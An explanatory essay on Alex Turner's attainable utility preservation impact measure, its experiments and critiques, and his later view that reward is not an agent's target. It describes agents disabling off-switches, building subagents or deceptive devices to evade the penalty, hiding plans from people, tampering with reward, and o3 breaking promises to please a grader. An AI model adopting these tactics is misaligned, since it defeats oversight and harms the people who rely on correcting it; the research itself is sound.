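# Alex Turner's move away from impact measures and attainable utility preservation

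## The problem of side effects and Turner's proposed measure, 2018 to 2019

Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, researches AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. From 2018 to 2022 he was a leading researcher on impact measures, which are penalties meant to stop an AI system with an imperfect goal from doing large unintended damage. His own impact measure, attainable utility preservation (AUP), penalises an agent for changing how well it could pursue goals other than the one its designers gave it. In 2022 he wrote that AUP was pointless for aligning artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. He moved first to shard theory, a view of how trained minds acquire their motives, and then to steering vectors, which change a neural network's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal activations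 while it runs.

Turner began with a problem with the reward function, the rule that scores an agent's actions. Suppose a designer rewards a robot for crossing a room quickly, and a vase stands on the shortest path. The reward function has no penalty for breaking the vase, so the robot scores higher by walking through it than by going around. The broken vase is a side effect, a change that the task did not require. The designer can add a penalty for broken vases, but other rooms will contain other objects, and nobody can list them all in advance.

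Present-day software agents have the same problem. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that had to merge one file into another with a script that could run repeatedly without merging the same text twice. The agent met the requirement by emptying the source file. On 150 such tasks, frontier agents did what the user asked 95% of the time, but did it without the harm in question only 37% of the time. The researchers chose these tasks because other agents had already caused harm on them, so the 37% figure doesn't show how often agents avoid harm in ordinary use.

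Impact measures rest on the hope that, although it is hard to state exactly what we want, it is much easier to recognise when an action is a big deal. If so, a designer could give an AI a goal that is good enough, subtract a penalty for such actions, and still get useful work from it. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) deals with very powerful systems. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips has reason to seize the Earth's resources; with a working penalty, it would make a few more paperclips and leave the rest alone. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner also described the more modest use of getting a robot through a room full of breakable things without specifying each of them.

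### From changes in the world to changes in ability

To define impact, Armstrong and Levinstein started from the state of the world, but any action physically changes everything a little, and the changes spread. They therefore proposed describing the world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the largest difference that turning on the AI makes to the probability of any set of values for these variables. An AI that took over the world would presumably disturb some of them. They also sketched a variant that replaces the variables with a large set of utility functions (rules that score outcomes) and measures how much turning on the AI changes each expected score.

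A year later Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalizing actions that make other states harder to reach. Older methods had checked only whether the agent could get back to its starting state. That test gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, since neither can be undone. Relative reachability measures how much harder the agent's action has made it to reach each possible state of the environment, then averages the losses. Breaking a hundred vases gets a larger penalty than breaking one because it cuts off far more states. The agent weighs the penalty against reward, so an agent whose task is to make an omelette can still break eggs.

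Turner was then a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University, advised by Prasad Tadepalli. In his 2018 post *Towards a New Impact Measure*, he argued that the trouble came from trying to measure "effects on the world" at all. He proposed that impact is a change in the ability to achieve goals. He has since illustrated the point with a bomb, which matters if it goes off in a city because it ruins people's lives, but hardly counts if it goes off in an empty desert, even though it moves plenty of matter.

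Turner's definition counts gains in ability as well as losses. Making one paperclip leaves an agent able to do nearly everything it could do before. Turning the planet into paperclips greatly reduces what the agent can do, because it uses up resources that every other goal would need. Acquiring a great deal of computing power is a large gain, since it would help with almost any goal. Turner supported the idea with a short theorem showing that if an action changes how well an agent can achieve its own goal, it must also change how well the agent could achieve at least one other goal. Every useful action therefore incurs some penalty, provided the measure includes enough goals.

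Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that a broken vase is bad because people can no longer put it on the table, whereas AUP measures what the robot can no longer do. Turner agreed that convenience was a big part of the reason for measuring the robot's abilities. Designers know which actions a robot can take, but nobody knows how to write down the same thing for a human. He also argued that if people can still correct the robot, and the robot can still do the right thing once corrected, then there is a limit to what people have lost. He granted that one ability can exist without the other.

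The 2018 version was far from runnable. It used every computable utility function and measured each action's impact in units of a small reference action, such as making a single paperclip. Turner was confident about the central idea but more cautious about the mathematics, and he wrote, "I do not claim that AUP is presently AGI-safe."

### The 2019 formulas

The workable version appeared in *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), later retitled *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. The paper treats writing a reward function as a game with several rounds. In each round, the designers supply a reward function, the agent acts on it, and the designers notice what is wrong and supply a better one. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place in the first round does little harm. One that breaks expensive equipment also harms later rounds, because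 it may need that equipment to pursue the corrected reward function. The agent should therefore keep its ability to pursue the correct goal, even though nobody has yet told it what that goal is. Turner and colleagues hypothesized that an agent which preserves its ability to pursue a handful of arbitrary goals will usually preserve its ability to pursue the correct one too.

The arbitrary goals take the form of auxiliary reward functions. For each of them the agent learns Q-values. The Q-value of an action in a given situation is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less than earlier ones. One action, the no-op, consists of doing nothing. For an action *a* in a state *s*, the penalty adds up how far the action moves each auxiliary Q-value from what it would be under the no-op:

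Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op)|

The size of a Q-value is arbitrary, since doubling every reward doubles it without changing what the agent should do. Turner and colleagues therefore divide by the agent's total ability to achieve the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, no-op)

The agent then maximises its task reward R minus the scaled penalty, with a number λ that sets how much the penalty counts:

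AUP reward(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

An invented example shows the sums. Take three auxiliary goals, λ = 0.67, and two actions that each earn a task reward of 1.

| Action | Goal A | Goal B | Goal C | Penalty | AUP reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No-op | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 | no deduction |
| Damaging action | 4 | 8 | 0 | 6 + 0 + 6 = 12 | 1 − 0.67 × 12/24 = 0.665 |
| Careful action | 9 | 8 | 6 | 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 | 1 − 0.67 × 1/24 ≈ 0.97 |

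The agent prefers the careful action without anyone having to tell it what the damage was. But the penalty doesn't rule out damage. If the damaging action earned 1.5 and the careful one still earned 1, the agent would do the damage, because after the penalty it would get 1.165 rather than 0.97. A higher λ increases the penalty, but in Turner and colleagues' experiments, an agent with λ above 1 never finishes its task. Reaching the goal ends the run, after which the agent can achieve nothing else and every auxiliary Q-value is zero. The penalty then equals the scale, so finishing the task is worth 1 − λ. Turner and colleagues suggested that a designer start with a high λ and lower it until the agent begins to do useful work, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that is not cautious enough.

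The penalty uses an absolute value to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though this also penalizes a robot for getting better at doing what we want. An agent that is switched off can achieve nothing, so if doing nothing would lead to shutdown, all its no-op Q-values are close to zero. Disabling the off-switch raises its Q-values for almost any goal. A measure that counts only decreases would not penalize this, but AUP counts it as a very large change. Krakovna and colleagues noted that the absolute value also discourages an agent from making changes for the better.

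The measure also compares each action with doing nothing at that step, a baseline called stepwise inaction. Comparing with the starting state instead would penalise the agent for changes it didn't cause, such as the movement of a clock's hands, and would give it a reason to stop other people from changing anything. Comparing with a world in which the agent had never acted avoids this but creates another problem. Suppose a robot earns reward for saving a vase from disposal. Without the robot, the vase would be gone, so the penalty continues for as long as the vase survives, and the robot does best to save the vase, collect the reward and then throw the vase away. Under the stepwise inaction baseline, the robot is penalised for the rescue only once and has no reason to undo it.

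This baseline also has problems. Filan raised an example from later work by Krakovna, in which an agent opens a door to leave a house and the wind will come in and break a vase. Once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalized. Turner said he did not yet know how to keep the baseline's benefits without this result. Krakovna and colleagues pointed to driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car incurs no penalty. Turner replied that "doing nothing" needs a better definition in the driving case, and that the stepwise comparison itself is sound. Even if he is right, the designer would have to specify something new for each kind of task, and avoiding that work was much of the attraction.

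### The gridworld tests

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds, small boards on which an agent moves one square at a time or stays put. Each gridworld was designed around a single side effect.

In Options, a crate blocks the way to the goal. The quickest route pushes it permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer route leaves it recoverable. In Damage, a person paces across the agent's path, and the agent should not bump into them. Correction has an off-switch that ends the run after two steps unless the agent disables it. The agent cannot reach the goal in that time, so it should accept shutdown and fail at the task. The remaining two levels test whether the penalty itself creates bad behaviour. Offset rewards the agent for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt and tests whether it puts the vase back afterwards. In Interference, a pallet is moving towards a person, and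 the agent should let it arrive.

The agent got a reward of 1 for completing the task. The researchers also kept a score that the agent never saw, which deducted 2 points for the side effect. By default they used 30 auxiliary reward functions, which assigned random numbers to the states of the board and so carried no information about crates, people or vases. The agent learned its Q-values over 6,000 runs, moving at random for the first 4,000.

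They compared several versions of AUP. The "model-free" version used only the Q-values it had learned and looked one step ahead. The full version also planned nine steps ahead, using a perfect model of the board. They tested three more planning versions, each with one design choice changed, to see which choices mattered.

| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
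| AUP with planning | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| AUP, penalising decreases only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

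Model-free AUP disabled the off-switch, which the absolute value was meant to prevent. This happened because a Q-value assumes that the agent acts as well as possible after its first action. Take an auxiliary goal that gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays switched on. With the discount used in the experiments, 0.996 per step, staying on forever has a value of 250. If the agent disables the switch now, it gets the 250. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the second step, so the no-op has a Q-value of 249. The penalty is the difference, which is only 1. Planning fixes this by having the agent compare disabling the switch and then waiting with waiting throughout. If it waits throughout, it ends up switched off with a Q-value of zero, so the penalty for disabling the switch is 250.

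It was surprising that five random goals were enough. If an agent's ability to achieve one goal were unrelated to its ability to achieve another, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of random goals to get one that resembled the correct goal. The natural explanation is that these abilities rise and fall together. An agent that has wedged a crate in a corner, for example, is less able to achieve any goal that requires the crate to be elsewhere. Turner told AXRP that in 2019 he had no formal account of why this happens, and that he wrote his next paper to find one. The size of the worlds may also matter. In his 2020 post *Attainable Utility Preservation: Empirical Results*, Turner wrote that Correction has about 19 states, and that performance in Options, which has many more, suffered most when he cut the number of auxiliary goals.

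On these tests, rather little of AUP's advantage over relative reachability came from the idea of attainable utility, as the researchers themselves said. Relative reachability failed Correction because it penalised only decreases, and failed Offset because it compared the world with one in which the agent had never acted. AUP failed the same two levels with the same settings. Turner and colleagues wrote that they expected relative reachability to pass all five levels with their two design choices, though they did not run that version. In his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote more firmly that it "would also pass".

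Experiments in a 2019 revision of Krakovna and colleagues' paper support most of this. With the stepwise comparison, relative reachability and attainable utility both performed almost as well as possible on all three boards where the researchers tried it. On the off-switch board, the agent using relative reachability disabled the switch when it was penalised only for decreases in reachability, but left the switch alone when it was also penalised for increases. The researchers could run this test only with the older comparison, which measures change against what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Nobody had therefore yet shown relative reachability passing Correction with both the stepwise comparison and the penalty for increases.

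AUP did have an advantage of its own, which was that it needed less computation. Relative reachability in its exact form needs an estimate for every pair of states, and Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged that this is infeasible for anything more complex than a gridworld. AUP needs one set of Q-values for each auxiliary goal, however many states there are. The difference is trivial on a board with 19 states, but it allowed Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) to try AUP in SafeLife, a game with billions of states, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*.

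## Larger claims, a harder test and the objections, 2019 to 2021

SafeLife uses the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which each grid cell lives or dies at each step depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. A small disturbance can spread across the board, so damage may show up only much later. The agent walks around, creates or destroys the cells next to it, and earns reward for a task such as filling certain areas with grey cells. The task reward ignores the board's green cells. To score side effects, the researchers compared the green cells at the end of a run with the pattern that would have developed without the agent, and measured how far cells would have to move to turn one pattern into the other. An agent that leaves the green cells alone scores zero, and disturbing a single pattern adds about 4.

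With billions of states, an agent would need far too much experience to learn Q-values for the random goals used in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues instead let the agent act at random for 100,000 steps and used the screens it saw to train an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its input and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder compressed each screen to a single number, which became the only auxiliary reward, and nobody chose what that number should track. The agent spent the next million steps learning Q-values for this reward and the last 3.9 million learning the task under the AUP penalty. During that stage the penalty's weight, λ, rose slowly from 0.001 to 0.1, because an agent that is penalized heavily too early learns to do nothing.

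The main comparison was with PPO, a standard learning algorithm, trained on the task reward alone. A "naive" agent received a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value.

| Task | AUP's side effects compared with PPO's | AUP's task reward | Naive agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build grey cells | 28% | above PPO | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| Build, with more green cells | 63% | below PPO | fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |
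| Build, with yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% of PPO | usually no reward at all |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | equal to PPO | far fewer side effects and less reward than AUP |

The naive agent did well on the three static boards because a penalty for changing any cell is close to the hidden score itself. On the board with random yellow cells, where much of the change was not the agent's doing, it wandered erratically. AUP handled that board and still did the task, which is the paper's best evidence for the method. Turner and colleagues also tried an auxiliary reward made from a random weighting of the screen, with no autoencoder. It cut side effects by 48% on the yellow-cell board but achieved little on the others.

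The results only partly fit the theory behind AUP. If the method works by preserving the ability to pursue many goals, more auxiliary goals should help, as they had in the gridworlds. In SafeLife, one auxiliary goal worked well and more than two worked poorly, and Turner and colleagues could not say why. They also tested agents on the same boards used for training, usually eight at a time, and side effects tended to increase with the number of boards. In a separate set of runs on the easiest building task, AUP earned 98% of PPO's reward with just over half its side effects, a smaller improvement than in the main experiment. Still, for every number of boards they tried, even the worst AUP setting caused fewer side effects than PPO.

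### From broken vases to takeover

Turner was meanwhile making a much larger claim in *Reframing Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019), a sequence of partly hand-drawn posts that took him about 700 hours and that he finished in February 2020. He thought power, meaning an agent's average ability to achieve a wide range of goals, was a large part of why an AI with a slightly wrong goal would be catastrophic. The wrong goal easily explains why the AI would do somewhat badly by human standards but, as he later said on AXRP, it does not explain why the result should be so bad that everyone dies.

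Turner conjectured that an agent that optimally pursues a goal not aligned with ours tends to cause a catastrophe, because gaining power helps it achieve that goal. For example, an agent built to make paperclips could make more of them by seizing the Earth's resources. He called this the catastrophic convergence conjecture. It does not cover goals that reward catastrophe directly. Turner supported it partly with theorems about optimal agents in simplified environments, but he later questioned how relevant those theorems were to real AI systems.

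If the conjecture is true, designers only have to remove an agent's incentive to gain power, not describe every catastrophe. Turner distinguished this idea, which he called the conceptual version of AUP, from any formula meant to implement it. Under this version, an agent built to make paperclips would improve its production process a little but would not copy itself or build many factories. The same penalty would stop a well-intentioned agent from gaining the power to block dangerous AIs, so nobody could rely on such an agent to secure the future by itself.

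To turn the idea into a formula for a superhuman agent, Turner first considered a single auxiliary goal, staying switched on. Nearly any gain in power makes survival easier, so a penalty on changes in the agent's ability to survive seemed to apply to the classic takeover scenarios. But a clever agent could build a machine that watches it and limits it to its original chance of survival whenever it starts trying to maximise that chance. The agent could then gain as much power as it liked without changing its measured ability to survive.

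He therefore replaced survival with the agent's own task reward, so that the agent pays for becoming more able to earn that reward. It can't raise its ability to earn the reward while holding the measured ability down, since the two are now the same quantity. Three further changes followed. He left out the reward an action earns immediately, because otherwise the agent would pay for doing its job. He counted only increases in ability. And he divided by what the agent loses by waiting one step, because a superhuman agent's prospects are so good to begin with that even a takeover might improve them only slightly:

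Penalty(s, a) = λ · max(V(after a) − V(after no-op), 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, no-op))

Here V is the total future reward the agent can expect from a state if it acts as well as possible. In an invented example that ignores the discount on later rewards, a paperclip agent can expect 100 in total, or 99 if it wastes a step, so the denominator is 1. Making paperclips in the ordinary way earns 0.9 now and leaves 99.1 to come, for a penalty of 0.1λ. Building a factory earns nothing now and leaves 100 to come, for a penalty of λ. The two actions would otherwise be equally good, so the penalty leads the agent to make paperclips.

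Turner tried the formula on Correction, the gridworld with the off-switch. Model-free AUP had disabled the switch whenever λ was 1 or less, whereas the new version did so only when λ was 0.125 or less. In real use, designers would again start with a high λ and lower it. If every catastrophic plan gained the agent, say, ten times as much power as the intended plan, the agent would start on the intended plan well before λ was low enough to make a catastrophic one worthwhile.

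In the last post he put numbers on his beliefs:

| Statement | Turner's credence, February 2020 |
|---|---|
| A simple closed-form solution to avoiding catastrophe exists | 25% |
| For superhuman agents, penalising gains in the agent's ability to achieve its own goal works better than penalising gains for other goals | 65% |
| Some version of AUP solves side effects for an extremely wide class of real tasks, with subhuman agents | 65% |
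| The catastrophic convergence conjecture is true | 70% |
| Powerful reinforcement learning on arbitrary reward signals generally produces agents that try to take over the world | 75% |
| The conceptual version of AUP prevents catastrophe, if the conjecture is true | 85% |
| Attainable utility describes how people feel when something affects them | 95% |

Together, these figures give about a 60% chance (0.70 × 0.85) that the conjecture was true and that a perfect penalty on power would prevent catastrophe. Turner was much less confident that anyone could write the penalty down. His 25% estimate also covered only outer alignment, which means specifying the right objective. Whether training would produce a system that actually pursues that objective, known as inner alignment, was a separate problem.

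### Would it measure the right thing, and would it help?

Many researchers doubted the programme from early on. Oliver Habryka recommended a grant for Turner in 2019 but wrote that he thought impact measures were very unlikely to bring much progress on the core problems of alignment. Turner responded by asking on the forum LessWrong why people were pessimistic.

Daniel Filan answered that any computer doing important work changes the world enormously. Its heat moves air molecules, which alters the weather, which alters who meets whom and which children are born. To ignore all this, an impact measure would need to describe the world much as humans do when they judge outcomes. Teaching it to do so might take as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, in which case the impact measure would be unnecessary. Victoria Krakovna, who led the work on relative reachability, agreed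 that this was a major problem. She expected most random auxiliary goals to reward particular arrangements of air molecules. She also saw a dilemma over unpredictable knock-on effects. A penalty that counted them would make every action high-impact, but one that ignored them would let a capable agent cause damage through them.

Turner replied that they were still thinking about changes in the world, not changes in ability. Krakovna accepted that her point about air molecules did not apply if the auxiliary goal was survival, though it does still apply to goals drawn at random. When Filan raised a version of it on AXRP in 2021, Turner said that designers should express auxiliary goals in the same terms as the task reward, which would normally refer to objects, not molecules. That seems sensible, and the SafeLife results suggest that even a crude summary of the scene can be enough. But choosing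 the terms takes some human judgement, which weakens the claim that AUP needs no information about human values. Krakovna didn't regard this as fatal, since choosing a reasonable set of goals should be much easier than specifying everything people care about.

Wei Dai, another contributor to the thread, thought that AUP avoided the complexity of human values by aiming only to prevent catastrophic side effects. If so, an AI that was safe only because of AUP could still do a lot of ordinary damage. People could justify using it to reduce the risk of human extinction but not to invent a better widget. A later commenter cited SafeLife as evidence against this view, but admitted that it was very different from the real world.

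Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter on alignment research, argued that three requirements for an impact measure conflict: it should not depend on human values, it should rule out every catastrophe, and it should leave the agent able to do something useful. Turner's 2018 list of requirements had focused on the first two. Shah pointed out that a fixed penalty of 1.01 on everything, slightly more than the most an agent could earn, would satisfy nearly the whole list, but the agent would never act. Turner's answer was to lower λ until the agent becomes useful. That works only if useful plans gain much less power than catastrophic ones, which nobody had shown for a task that matters. In SafeLife, the agent became more cautious when λ rose to 0.5, and at higher values it stopped moving.

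The contributor Vaniver argued that splitting a problem helps when the parts don't depend on each other, and he thought that solving impact separately brought nobody closer to solving alignment. Turner asked why getting the penalty right wouldn't be enough. Vaniver replied that if the goal hugely overvalues some outcome, the agent will accept even a large, correctly measured penalty to reach it. A designer can raise λ, but that brings back Shah's problem. Vaniver still supported the research, because trying to define impact showed how the parts of alignment fit together.

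Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whom Turner quoted when he opened the thread, doubted that disasters would come from an AI having a large impact when people wanted a small one. He expected AI to make the world change ever faster, until people no longer understood events well enough to steer them and had no time to stop. They would want AI to help negotiate agreements and improve institutions, and it is hard to say what "low impact" would mean for such work. Turner never had much of an answer to this. In February 2020 he listed it among his own concerns, writing that it wasn't clear how limiting any single agent would stop the world from drifting off course.

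### Ways around the penalty

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, objected in the same thread that an agent with an impact measure still optimises just as hard, so it will look for a plan that exploits any error in the penalty, however small. He preferred to work on agents that don't try to get the highest possible score.

Turner had known about this danger from the start. In *Towards a New Impact Measure* he listed tactics that people had already found. An agent could build a device that detects which goal the agent is pursuing and feeds it observations that keep its auxiliary scores constant, leaving it free to pursue its real goal. It could take early steps to reduce a later penalty, or delay the effects of its plan until after the period the penalty covers. It could also hide its plans from people, or restrain those people, so that their reactions did not add to the penalty.

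His remedy, "intent verification", imposes a penalty of 1.01 on any action that does not make the agent's own goal more attainable than doing nothing would. Building a device to fool the penalty should include at least one step that doesn't help with the goal, so the agent would reject the whole plan. This works only if behaviour is divided finely enough. An action as broad as "go to the store and buy food" could hide such a step, and Turner had only the outline of a fix for these cases. A preparatory step that earns nothing immediately also passes intent verification only if it makes the agent's goal more attainable, but his 2020 formula penalises it for doing so.

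Stuart Armstrong, who had worked on impact measures before Turner, found a more general way around the penalty, which he summarised in *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*. The agent builds a second agent that does what the penalty was meant to prevent. In his fullest example, a robot earns reward when any robot presses a blue button, and the penalty is based on how quickly the first robot could reach a red button. The first robot assembles a second from parts lying nearby and programs it to pursue the first robot's goal unless the first robot heads for the red button. In that case, the second robot helps or hinders it just enough that the trip takes as long as it would have before.

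The first robot's ability to reach the red button never changes, so building the helper incurs no penalty. From then on the first robot does nothing, and because AUP compares each action with doing nothing at that step, the penalty stays at zero whatever the helper does. Looking further ahead doesn't solve the problem, since the helper can keep the first robot's abilities constant in the imagined futures used to calculate the penalty and behave differently in the real one. Comparing with a world in which the robot had never acted does restrict the helper somewhat, but it brings back the incentive to undo good work, which was why Turner had rejected that baseline. Designers can't simply count the helper's abilities as the first robot's own, because they would first have to define a helper. Armstrong noted that a boulder rolling towards the blue button would do the same job, and it makes no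 sense to ask what a boulder could have chosen to do.

Turner hoped that his 2020 formula would remove the agent's incentive to build a helper. A helper that keeps the agent's ability to earn its own reward constant also keeps the agent from earning more, so the agent would have no reason to build one. Armstrong found a way around this too. The agent programs the helper to hold the agent back for one turn if the helper is finished on time, and to start maximising the reward at once if the helper is finished a turn late. The agent then has the same expected future reward whether it continues building or pauses for a turn, so the measured gain in power is zero at every step of construction.

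Turner broadly accepted that an agent can defeat AUP if it can restrict its own future actions, but he did not think this ruled out the approach. People had announced fatal flaws in AUP many times, he wrote, and each had turned out to be a fixable design choice, so he expected the same here. He acknowledged that this flaw had survived all his other improvements, which was some evidence that it was harder to fix. The earlier fixes are weak support for optimism about a superhuman agent, because they cover only the loopholes that a few people had noticed. SafeLife doesn't support that optimism either, because it gives the agent no second robot to program.

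### Doubts before 2022

While finishing *Reframing Impact*, Turner wrote that he was not very excited about using impact measures to restrain advanced AI. He argued that safety measures that slow training or reduce performance tempt people to cut corners. If several groups have powerful AI and none can align it, the first to loosen the penalty too far, or drop it, causes disaster for everyone. He valued the research for making people less confused about power, impact and why an AI might seek control. In a 2020 comment, he agreed with critics that there was no good explanation of how impact measures would scale to AGI or help much with inner alignment. He continued because the work kept producing surprising experiments and theory, but said he might change direction after his doctorate.

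By the time of his AXRP interview in September 2021, Turner doubted the framework itself. He imagined a world where every developer has an AI with a knob for how much impact to allow, and said he expected someone to turn it too far. Inner alignment now seemed to him the more pressing problem, because nobody knew how to train an agent to reliably pursue any chosen goal, even one as simple as seeing the colour red. He thought that maximising an objective was an unnatural way to get the behaviour people want from advanced AI. He also leaned towards thinking that there was no clean way to penalise power within that framework, which the 2020 formula had tried to do. He said AUP might make a system easier to switch off but would do little to stop a capable one from manipulating people, and he would not call such a system correctable.

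In the comments under the interview, a listener asked whether low-impact AI would let people build systems with possibly bad goals, watch them go wrong and then fix them. The reply is evidently Turner's, since the writer defends "the concept I spelled out". He thought the listener's idea was roughly right for small deployments, such as a warehouse robot that might otherwise smash furniture. For AI powerful enough to transform society, he wrote, "I'm currently not optimistic about that use case for impact measures."

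## Why he gave up on impact measures, and how his reasons hold up

When he finished his doctorate in 2022, Turner published a retrospective on it, much of which is about his own mistakes. In a list of achievements he was proud of, he wrote that AUP is "pointless for AGI alignment", though in the same sentence he called it cool that preserving a single random goal had made an agent cautious in SafeLife. He also wished he had dropped his research on both impact measures and power-seeking "way earlier".

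In the retrospective, Turner mostly explained why he had kept working on AUP for so long, and gave no technical argument against it. One reason was that he found the work comfortable. In the summer of 2019, Daniel Filan suggested that he put together an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uneasy because he didn't know where some of the problems belonged in it, and he told himself that it made more sense to read more papers first. He went back to work with clear boundaries, where he enjoyed proving new theorems. By 2022 he thought his reason for waiting had been a rationalisation, since nobody ever feels ready to put all the pieces together.

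The self-criticism seems fair. Drawing that picture means saying where a penalty on one agent's impact fits into it, and Turner never had much of an answer to Christiano's doubts on that point. But this is a criticism of how he chose problems, and a method that is comfortable to work on can still be right.

The other explanation is psychological. In early 2022 Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, brought Turner the ideas that became shard theory. Turner gave them only about a 5% chance of being a direct and reasonably short path to solving alignment, but they made him more hopeful about the problem as a whole. At the same time he grew more pessimistic about AUP and several rival approaches, such as recursive reward modelling, in which people use AI assistants to help them judge a stronger AI's work. Yet he noticed that his new understanding gave him no specific objection to any of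 them. He guessed that he had clung to the idea that they could work because he didn't want to admit how confused he was, and that a new source of hope had made it safe to do so.

Turner's change of mood is very weak evidence against AUP, but it is a better reason to doubt his earlier confidence. If wishful thinking was supporting his views, the probabilities he published in 2020 deserve less weight. The stronger arguments against AUP, including Armstrong's example of a robot that builds a helper and Shah's point about the conflict between safety and usefulness, were already several years old. Turner cited neither of these in the retrospective.

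### Reward as a training signal

In July 2022 Turner made an argument that does bear on the method. After spending thousands of hours proving theorems about agents that maximise reward, he argued that a trained agent does not, in general, aim at reward.

In the kind of training he had in mind, an agent acts, and a learning algorithm then adjusts its neural network to make actions followed by high reward more likely in similar situations. Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The network is presumably processing rubbish and bins at that moment, so the adjustment strengthens whatever in it leads the robot to spot rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot works out that the button causes these adjustments. It could seize the button, but its training has not strengthened any tendency to act for the sake of reward. Pressing the button would also train it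 to press buttons and leave rubbish on the floor, and its existing motives give it a reason to avoid that.

Turner called an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. He thought such agents were possible but not the default. He answered the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward by arguing that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that primarily pursue it.

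If he was right, AUP loses its main premise as a plan for superhuman AI. He had written the 2020 formula for an agent that compares plans by their penalised reward and picks the best. If reward only shapes habits, a designer can get the formula right and still end up with an agent that has no particular interest in keeping its impact low. The formula determines how training adjusts the agent, but the agent's behaviour in unfamiliar situations depends on the habits those adjustments happened to produce. When he criticised maximisation on AXRP in 2021, he had in mind an AI that surveys all the outcomes it could bring about and uses some rule to find the best one. A year later he doubted that training would produce such an AI.

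The same argument weakens some of the objections to AUP. Demski's agent, which looks for any error in the penalty, and Armstrong's robot both search for the plan with the highest penalised score. A network that has only learned cautious habits may never search for such a plan.

The SafeLife result still holds because it never depended on what the agent was trying to do. Turner and colleagues changed the training signal and then measured the damage to the green cells. In terms of his 2022 argument, moves that changed the agent's prospects for the auxiliary goal earned less reinforcement, so the network learned to make fewer of them. The researchers tested the agent on the boards it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show whether it would have stayed careful on unfamiliar ones. The planning agent in the gridworlds, by contrast, did have reward as its target, because it was designed to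 search nine steps ahead for the best penalised reward.

Critics pressed him on agents of that kind. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Others argued more narrowly that it is the target for any agent that plans by optimising a reward function. One commenter objected to posts that treat PPO, the algorithm in the SafeLife comparison, as the normal case and mention planning systems such as the game-playing program AlphaZero only in a footnote. Turner partly accepted the criticism, and in 2023 he added a note limiting the essay's claims to methods like PPO.

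Another commenter thought that the dispute conflated what the learning algorithm optimises with what the trained network optimises. The distinction is very helpful, because the algorithm clearly increases reward, but whether the resulting network aims for reward is a question for experiment.

### Do trained models pursue reward?

By 2025 Turner had given up one of his arguments. He had reasoned that an agent early in training would not know about reward, so training would have no thoughts about reward to strengthen. But language models are trained on text about reward, and about AIs that seek it, before reinforcement learning begins. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce it spontaneously.

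He also distinguishes reward-seeking from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, such as hard-coding the expected answers to tests. Models often do this, and he doesn't count it against his claim. His prediction fails only if an ordinarily trained system chooses reward over the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and also tries to influence the reward signal. The last condition makes this standard stricter than his 2022 definition.

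In a 2024 study, Anthropic trained models on increasingly serious kinds of cheating, starting with flattery. In rare cases, the models went on to modify their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. The researchers stressed that this happened at all, while Turner stressed how seldom the models did it when they could. The rarity supports Turner's view of what models *primarily* aim at.

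Later evidence supports his reasons less well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's work, rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

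| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

A model that cared only about finishing tasks should not have reacted so strongly to what a grader was said to want. In separate coding tests with no grader, the researchers set what users wanted against what developers wanted, and the model's sensitivity changed comparatively little during training. These were versions of o3 without safety training, so the figures don't describe the product that people used. The method also doesn't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else. The promise test involves no tampering, so Turner's prediction stands. But he had expected reward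 to be a fairly weak motive, and it does not look weak in the late version of o3.

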